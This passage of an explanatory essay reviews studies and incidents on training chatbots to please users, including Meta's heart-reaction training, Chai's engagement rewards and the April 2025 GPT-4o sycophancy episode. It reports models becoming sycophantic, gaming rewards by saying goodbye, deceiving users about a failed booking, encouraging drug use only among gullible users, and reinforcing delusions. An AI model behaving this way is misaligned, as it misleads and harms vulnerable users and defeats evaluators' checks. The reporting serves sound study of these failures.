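Shi and colleagues also found a problem with SocioT Warmth, the wording-based metric that the *Nature* study used to choose which versions of its models to test. When people rated the empathy of different responses to the same question, the metric matched their judgment of which of two responses was more empathetic only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It gave "Just OK." a score of 0.187 and a three-part message of sympathy only 0.091. Ibrahim and colleagues had separately confirmed that people found their trained models warmer, so their main finding does not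 depend on the metric. But a developer who used it as a reward could end up training a model to be brief rather than warm.

The models in both studies learned only by imitating examples, so neither study shows what training on ratings would do. Training on ratings could do less damage than imitation if raters notice errors and mark them down, or more if they reward errors that please them.

### Training on annotators' choices

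In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that matching a user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The evidence on whether annotators reward agreement has since become more mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure to agree is localised and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models imitate earlier in training. The researchers identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with sycophancy, then measured how strongly each kind of data matched it. Preference data matched it more strongly than the example answers did for only one model, OLMo 3. This measures what the data resembles, which may differ from what a model learns from it. But the result fits the finding that imitation alone can make a model more sycophantic, and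 it means a developer who corrected the ratings could still teach sycophancy through the example answers.

Preference training may also make a model less likely to check that it has understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2023) linked training on preference data to a decline in steps that establish shared understanding, such as asking clarifying questions. A pharmacist would probably ask about fever, allergies and other medicines before advising someone with a cold. A rater comparing two single replies can mistake such a question for a failure to answer, and see a reply that assumes the missing facts as complete.

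A developer could reward questions directly, but an early experiment in rewarding social signals suggests that this is easy to exploit.

### Rewarding people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained small chatbots on real people's reactions. They collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from a public website. Their reward combined several signals, including how positive the person's messages were, how much the person typed, how long they stayed and how often they wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the person had said.

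Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as the system allowed, even when this made no sense. With the penalty, it wrote more realistic sentences and became polite, supportive and cheerful, but it was not necessarily following the conversation. When one user told it not to apologise because it had done a good job, it replied "that's really nice to me".

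The best trained versions drew more positive reactions than the original model, as intended. But 90 paid participants who talked to the chatbots did not rate the trained versions any higher in quality. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

The researchers also trained separate chatbots on one signal at a time. Of the eight chatbots, the one rewarded for making people laugh was rated second-highest for empathy, at 3.20 out of 7, but lowest for how well its replies related to what the person had said, at 1.93. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order may be due to chance, but people could find a chatbot fairly empathetic and still notice that it didn't follow what they were saying. The chatbot rewarded for positive messages had the highest ratings for quality, relatedness and empathy. Some social signals therefore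 work much better than others, at least in casual conversation, where there is no task to get wrong.

A robot tutor had better results with a reward that included what children learned. *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) tested the tutor, a robot called Tega, in American schools. Over three months, Tega told stories to children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English, and asked them to retell the stories. The study had 67 children in three groups. For one group, the robot learned which books suited each child. A second group had the same robot with a fixed series of books, and a third had no robot.

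Half the robot's reward was for engagement. The robot gained points if the child answered its questions and more if the child's face looked lively, and lost points if the child didn't answer. The other half was for learning, which the robot measured from the child's retelling. It gained the most points for learning when the child used an unfamiliar word in a sentence at or above their usual level of grammar. The researchers included engagement partly so that the robot would not choose the hardest book every time.

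Children in the personalised group were more engaged than those with the fixed series. They also learned and remembered more of the target words, and used more of the target grammar, than either other group. A reward based partly on social signals can therefore accompany benefits. But no group had a robot that learned from engagement alone, so the experiment can't show how much each half of the reward contributed.

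Park and colleagues also limited what the robot could change. It could choose a different book, but its expressions, small talk and use of the child's name were the same in both robot groups, so it could not raise its engagement score by becoming more charming. A language model trained on the same reward could change every word of its answer, which would give it many more ways to please people without helping them.

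*Robofriend* (2023) describes a storytelling teddy bear with a simpler reward. The bear uses a camera to estimate whether a group of children is engaged, and learns which actions keep their attention. The reward can be high whether the children are following the story or just watching the bear.

### Rewarding a simulated user

Training on real people is slow, and exposing them to a possibly harmful assistant would be hard to justify, so several teams have used a language model to play the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also describes work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators into misjudging answers to factual and coding questions.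 Williams and colleagues wanted to see what an assistant would learn from users who were easier to please.

In one test, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. This resembles the earlier theoretical example of an assistant that hides an installation error. In another test, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It had behaved well before training, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

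The most worrying result came when only 2 percent of the simulated users in the second test would reward encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average results across all users could therefore look excellent even if the most suggestible users got dangerous answers.

The researchers made this easier than it would be in a real product. The background given to the assistant hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on it, and the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. But real users also reveal a lot about themselves, and companies have since trained on real reactions, including the hearts that Meta collects.

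Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training reduced the harm only a little, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led the assistant to manipulate people more subtly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

In *RLVER*, a Tencent project, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant using a simulated user's emotions. The simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The assistant's reward is the score at the end of the conversation. They told the assistant that its goal was to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

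On a test of supportive conversation, training raised the average emotion score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that left the simulated user very unhappy fell from 76 to 9 percent. But by default the same language model played the user in training and in the test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that particular model responds well to.

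Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each score through explicit reasoning steps. These steps make the score easier to inspect, but they don't verify that the advice was good. During training, the assistant moved from solving problems towards praise and empathy, and it rarely gave advice. *RLVER* describes advice and problem analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward discourages. Discouraging them makes sense when someone only wants to be heard, but for the person with the cold, the advice about antibiotics matters most.

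An automated judge rated the trained models higher for offering practical solutions, so training did not simply replace help with flattery. Their general abilities also changed little. The best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics, rose from 26.7 to 28.0 in coding, and fell from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions. None of these tests measures whether a model tells users the truth, and the *Nature* study's warm models also did well in mathematics while making more factual errors.

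Shi and colleagues partly filled this gap by training the same Qwen model with a reward that consisted mainly of another language model's ratings of empathy. The model's score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35 to 29 percent, and its score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 26 to 20 percent. Its scores on misconceptions and medical knowledge did not fall.

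Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on a direct warmth rating, and it caused moderate harm on only some tests. The reward also included a smaller score for qualities such as logic and accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against. The researchers ran the training only once, on a small model, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the harm.

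### Keeping a model warm and accurate

If the damage comes from using the same warm style for everything, a developer could train a model to vary its tone. Shi and colleagues built a new set of 4,803 examples that matched the kinds of task in their tests. In one version all the answers were warm, while in the other they were direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and safety, and warm with people who needed emotional support.

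Both versions avoided most of the earlier loss. On general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, the warm models lost less than one point on average, and the models with varied tone lost about two. This is good evidence that a model can be warm without being much worse at factual questions, although some of the medical training examples came from the same collection as the test.

Honesty under pressure was a different matter. The table gives the percentage of honest responses on MASK.

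| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and matching the tone to the task did better in each. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that warmth is not the root cause, because both versions used the same questions and differed in how GPT-4o had answered them. However, the test has only 125 items, and in the experiment with old ChatGPT conversations, the warm models were slightly more honest than those trained on the original answers. Varying the tone made Llama less sycophantic, but the model still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 percent of the time. It also reduced warmth somewhat, as the uniformly warm versions scored highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons.

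Matching tone to topic is also difficult when one message contains both a feeling and a medical question. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, and accuracy in medical reasoning fell for five of the six models. The untrained Llama's accuracy dropped from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. Such replies leave an upset person without an answer, which is a different failure from telling them what they want to hear.

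Changing a model's tone with written instructions is easier than training it, but has similar problems. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73 to 62 percent. When they told it to be warm only on emotional topics, it scored 75 percent, but its answers to counselling questions were less empathetic than those of a version told to avoid emotional language.

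The same trade-off appears in much newer models. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy and coldness separately in conversations with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to give users support the situation called for. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

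## Tests and incidents in live products

Most of the training experiments relied on example answers or simulated users. A company with a popular chatbot can instead train on its users' reactions, then give the new version to some users at random and see what changes. Meta did this with the heart reactions users leave on its chatbot's messages.

### Meta's training on hearts

Han and colleagues began with a million of the chatbot's messages. Users had given a heart to a tenth of them, compared with about one in a thousand in ordinary use. The researchers trained a small Llama model to read up to ten turns of a conversation and predict whether the latest message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. These scores had a correlation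 of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tested each version on real users.

The model predicted approval very well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

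They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons predicted helpfulness. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for the baseline version, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each score had its own set of prompts, so the reward on the hearts prompts came from predicted hearts, and the helpfulness model did not score those answers.

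Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
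| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate version and by 28 percent with the aggressive one. Given the margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version and from 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive one.

### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye, so the goodbye doesn't necessarily cause the heart. But a chatbot can say goodbye at any point, which is easier than making a conversation go well.

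The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said "bye" each time. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Ordinary chatbots seldom say goodbye at the wrong time, so, as in the failures that Gao and colleagues described, the reward model's training data probably contained few such replies, and the model had little chance to learn that users don't like them.

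Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version and judged that the moderate one showed no visible reward hacking. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Its increase in goodbyes was about 60 percent as large as the aggressive version's, while its increase in hearts was only about a third as large.

But goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. Per million messages, the aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages with "bye" than the baseline and received about 280 more hearts. If each extra "bye" doubled the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, that would account for only about 21 of the 280. The rest probably came mostly from a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, which was the most visible change. Message length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual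 companionship.

The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a message, such as "How can I help you further?" Users may not miss many of these, but some were probably useful. In one example, a user says that their day is going badly, and the baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart leaves out the question and says that tough times are temporary. Without a follow-up question, a user with a cold might never mention that they have leftover antibiotics.

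### How much helpfulness fell

The researchers describe the falls in the helpfulness score as 4 and 16 percent, but only the gaps between such scores are meaningful, because the scores have no zero point. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the aggressive version's answer over the baseline's about 44 percent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 48 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. This conversion is rough because it treats the average gap as typical of every prompt, but it suggests that annotators would notice the loss from the aggressive version and could easily miss the loss from the moderate one.

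Helpfulness fell even though Han and colleagues generally found that hearts were positively correlated with helpfulness (and negatively correlated with safety). Their explanation is that a chatbot can change only so much in a given amount of training, so the more it changes to earn hearts, the less it improves in other ways. The baseline had also been through a full round of training for helpfulness and safety, so the versions trained on hearts may have become less helpful than they could have been, rather than less helpful than before. A developer who checked only the correlation between hearts and helpfulness would not have expected either kind of loss.

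Meta assigned users at random, so the experiment is good evidence that training on hearts caused the increase in hearts. It is much weaker evidence on whether users were better or worse off, because the helpfulness score only predicts what annotators would prefer. Nobody checked whether users had solved their problems or believed more false things afterwards.

The link between hearts and return visits is only a correlation, so it doesn't fill this gap. It held after the researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, and it was slightly stronger than the link for thumbs-up ratings. But a chatbot that earns extra hearts by saying goodbye may not bring anyone back. The live test compared hearts, so it can't show whether the extra hearts led to more return visits.

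Hearts also represent users unevenly. A user who leaves none may have been disappointed, satisfied or unaware of the button. People who bond with the chatbot have a disproportionate influence on a model that everyone uses.

### An earlier test of engagement

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already tested return visits directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a tiny language model by today's standards. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself on users' reactions.

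The researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button to ask for a different one, and the third whether the user would do both. The table shows the results over 30 days, relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
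|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations, but it increased the number of returning users by twice as much as selecting replies that kept users talking. Conversation length and return visits are different signals, although both count as engagement. A developer who used conversation length to measure loyalty would have picked the less effective of the two simpler reward models.

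Star ratings gave similar, tentative evidence that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out ones users love. Users gave 84 percent of rated replies the maximum of four stars, so the few lower ratings carried most of the information. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10 percent, but one that predicted four stars had no clear effect.

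Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so engagement is the right goal for it. That is reasonable for users who want entertainment, but less so for those who use the app in place of friends. The study randomly assigned new users to groups, so it can show that the reward models brought people back, but it did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or better informed after the 30 days.

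The two companies' signals also encouraged opposite behaviors, neither of which depends on what a user needs at the time. Hearts rewarded Meta's chatbot for ending conversations, while Chai's first reward model selected replies that would prolong them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta and Chai ran planned experiments, but OpenAI discovered a problem with user feedback only after it had changed the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company published two accounts of what happened within about a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

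In early 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o that changed several things at once, including the chatbot's memory, training data and use of feedback. It added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers made many candidate versions, picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested them on a small share of users. According to four employees, one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the company considered the return rate an important measure of success.

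OpenAI also had staff who tested new models by talking to them. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The *Times* reports that the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, and that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company put more weight on users' approval. OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy before release.

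The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one person mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious problems, such as encouraging anger, impulsive actions and negative emotions. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

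### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI added the thumbs ratings to the reward, the model did well in the company's usual tests, and users in the trial liked it. OpenAI then released it despite some testers' doubts. Why the model became sycophantic is less certain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it gave an "early assessment" in a longer account. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

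The *Times* gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This may be right, but settling it would require training the same model again without the thumbs ratings, and neither account describes such a comparison. Meta made that kind of comparison by training a version with no weight on hearts. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

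There are also signs that the problem began before the April update. Soon after the release of HH, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of them was a version from late March, which staff called GG, and the reward that OpenAI added in April can't have caused GG's sycophancy. After users complained about HH, OpenAI replaced it with GG, so hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that was less sycophantic than HH but still had the problem.

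OpenAI had other ways to train on users' preferences, and these may help explain the earlier sycophancy. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. The newspaper attributes much of the model's popularity to this method. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, so a large gain in popularity could come with almost no gain in tested ability. This isn't evidence that the training made the model worse, since making its answers more pleasant would not be expected to improve its scientific ability.

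The episode is clearer evidence about testing than about training. Users' preferences and return visits both favoured HH, as they had favoured the endorsing replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Because both measures rewarded the same flaw, their agreement did not make them more trustworthy. The public may have complained when the trial users had not because a compliment that is pleasant in a single answer can be embarrassing in every answer. The people who complained online may also have had different tastes from those in the trial.

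The reports of serious harm are harder to connect to any particular training signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. In some of the conversations, the chatbot reinforced delusions. But the HH version was the default for only a few days and the investigation covers many months, so most of the cases probably involved other versions.

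Journalists also learn of such cases because something has gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common these crises are. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Working out how many of them the chatbot had harmed would require knowing how many would have shown the same signs without it, or with a less flattering version.

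### Which conversations get a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of which conversations get good ratings, examined 563,612 interactions that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users had given 79.8 percent of them a thumbs-up. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of which answers annotators prefer.

The researchers were looking for conversations that might leave people with less control over their own lives. They had a Claude model grade each conversation for its potential to distort three things:

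- **Beliefs.** The assistant confirms something false or doubtful, as when it assures the person with the cold that antibiotics should help.
- **Values.** The assistant makes moral judgements for the user, such as declaring that their partner is toxic.
- **Actions.** The assistant makes personal decisions for the user or writes messages that they send as their own, such as the text that ends a relationship.

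Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held in every area of conversation, so it did not arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

However, the ratings can't show that users preferred distorting answers, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful ones. People who trust Claude a great deal may be more likely both to let it make their decisions and to press thumbs-up, whatever it says. Users also choose whether to rate, so those who do may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Finally, users rate a single message, but the researchers graded the whole conversation up to that point, so a thumbs-up may have been for a harmless message.

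Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to different replies, so their experiments fill part of this gap for advice about quarrels. Anthropic's data shows the same pattern among real users, who chose their own topics and had their own problems.

### When ratings register regret

The researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the potential distortion had actually happened. Some users sent a message Claude had written for them, then said it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations with signs that Claude had distorted a user's actions or values were rated below average. But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them. Some of these users believed elaborate conspiracies and thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

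The difference in ratings between distorted actions and distorted beliefs follows partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people expressing regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised distorted beliefs partly by statements of agreement, which usually come from satisfied people. The ratings would probably have differed in this direction whatever the consequences had been, so the difference is weak evidence that ratings correct themselves once people see them.

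Still, the difference shows that feedback depends on people discovering their mistakes. A person can regret messaging an ex-partner within minutes, because the reply is angry or no reply comes. But nobody can regret a false belief until they learn it is false, and someone whose cold clears up after taking leftover antibiotics probably never will.

Regret can also come too late to affect a rating. The researchers could find it only when the user expressed it in the same conversation, and many people who regret following advice presumably don't go back to tell the chatbot. Any thumbs-up they gave earlier would remain in the data as a sign of good advice.

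Such conversations are a small part of what people do with Claude. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8 percent. A developer who looked only at average ratings across all topics could easily miss a problem concentrated in those conversations.

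Anthropic points out in its summary that users often ask for these answers. They ask whether they were wrong, what they should do and what they should write, and they seldom argue with the reply. A less sycophantic model would not entirely solve this, because users can let even an assistant that never flatters them make their decisions.

### A preference model that did not amplify the problem

If users' ratings favour distorting answers, a model trained only on those ratings would probably learn to give more of them. But developers usually combine many kinds of data, so Sharma and colleagues tested which answers a standard preference model (also called a reward model) would reward. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

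The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which an assistant might give a distorting answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model judged which answers supported distortion. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, in which the preference model picks the highest-scoring answer from a group, to test whether it picked distorting answers more often as the groups grew.

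With the standard preference model, the share of distorting answers hardly changed and stayed close to the rate for answers chosen at random. To show how far selection could have moved that share in either direction, the researchers also tested two artificial preference models, one that always picked a distorting answer when there was one and another that always avoided them.

This result makes the ratings less worrying, because a user's thumbs-up does not directly determine a model's behaviour if the reward also reflects honesty and other considerations. It also fits OpenAI's belief that its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check until other changes weakened that signal. In both cases, the danger seems to depend on how much weight users' approval has relative to the rest of the reward.

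But the preference model didn't reduce distorting answers either, so this kind of selection wouldn't remove any that the assistant already gives. An unchanged average could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models. The prompts were artificial, and choosing from 32 answers is a fairly weak form of optimisation.

The judge may also have labelled some good answers as distorting. In one example, a user who says they can't think straight has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The answer labelled as distorting tells them to eat something now, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other answer also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model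 scored the first answer much higher (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would prefer it too, because someone in that state may not want to be asked to choose.

The other published examples have the same problem. In one, a parent asks what to do about a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Both answers advise keeping it off and differ mainly in how firmly they say so. The researchers acknowledge that their judge was inconsistent and sometimes distinguished between answers that gave identical advice. So the test partly measured directness, which can be what a user needs. The same may be true of some conversations that users rated highly, since directive advice also counted as a warning sign when those conversations were graded.

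### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and better at challenging delusions, but many users found it cold. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance", and who said the change made it harder to work. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

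OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Some of those users protested fiercely. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model on their own computers, and thousands of messages about it sent during a live podcast with Altman. Users objected that the newer GPT-5.2 was less in tune with them, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Users also objected that GPT-5.2's safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed.

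The 0.1 percent figure may make these users seem more marginal than they were. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their number at about 100,000, while To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* suggests there could have been hundreds of thousands. GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and selected it from a menu for each new chat. Most ChatGPT users couldn't choose it, so the figure doesn't show how many would have preferred it.

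The protests don't show how good the model was for people either. Users who disliked GPT-4o had no reason to campaign for it, and those it had harmed may have stopped using it or may not have recognised the harm. According to To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they had found its potential for harm hard to contain. But the campaigners may have been right that it helped them, and some had lost a tool they used for creative work. A clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought that a friendly chatbot might help isolated people practise social skills, though others might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

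People who benefited from GPT-4o and people who had become dependent on it would both have been upset to lose it, so researchers can't distinguish the two groups by their distress. OpenAI removed the model for everyone at once, which left no comparable group that kept it. Researchers could have learned more if the company had withdrawn it from randomly chosen users at different times and followed how they fared.

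### What developers say now

OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Such settings have an advantage over a single reward for everyone, because one person's taste for warmth need not change another person's answers. But they don't protect people who choose warmth and are also the most likely to be harmed by flattery.

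Companies still have commercial reasons to please users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

Sharma and colleagues write that companies now often train models on artificial examples based on written principles, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". They don't say how much of this feedback comes from paid annotators and how much from ordinary users.

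OpenAI's more recent statements are no more specific. The company says in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. This could mean that staff read users' complaints and decided which ones to act on, or that the company again rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A reward model trained on users' clicks will learn to favor flattery because users like it, whereas staff who read complaints can reject a request for more of it.

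## Ways to correct the ratings

To remove the influence of warmth from comparisons or clicks, a developer first has to estimate how large it is.

### Holding style fixed

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the public's votes, which gives every model a strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's organisers added style to the formula. With a single style feature, it becomes:

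log-odds that A's answer beats B's = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (z_A − z_B)

Here β is a model's strength, z is how much of the style an answer has, and γ is how strongly voters reward that style. The organisers estimate β and γ together, then rank the models by β alone. The ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style. A developer could similarly fit a style term alongside a reward model, then drop that term before training the assistant.

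Suppose z measures warmth in standard deviations and γ is 0.4. If two answers are equally good but one is a standard deviation warmer, the warmer one wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60 percent, of the votes. If an answer that much warmer wins only 55 percent, it has done worse than expected, and the formula predicts that it would win about 45 percent with warmth held equal.

The estimate depends on each model's warmth varying from answer to answer. If model A were always exactly one standard deviation warmer than model B, their contests could not show whether voters liked A's warmth or its advice.

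### What happened to the rankings

LMSYS controlled for an answer's length and how many headers, lists and bold phrases it had. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with between 0.019 and 0.031 for the others. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 56 percent of votes against it. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top model stayed first.

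LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site added emoji and tone to the features its rankings correct for in April 2025. A language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena described that version of Maverick as customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It is encouraging that the correction lowered the ranking of a model tuned to please people. But the rankings come from votes alone, so they can't show whether the models that rose helped people more.

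Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but this overstates the effect of tone because recent models tend to be more expressive and are probably better in other ways too. Once the formula accounted for the models' strengths and other style features, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length.

The tone labels also don't depend on what the user wrote, so a cheerful reply would get the same label whether the user had shared news of a death or a birthday. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, says this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Style also has different effects in different products. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary formula for search assistants while it studied how style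 affected those votes. A developer therefore can't safely estimate γ on one kind of conversation and apply it to another.

### What the correction removes and what it misses

The main objection to style control is that warmth may be part of the help, as when a kind answer persuades the person with the cold to see a doctor. The formula gives the same γ whether warmth won votes by charming people or by helping them, so the correction removes both effects.

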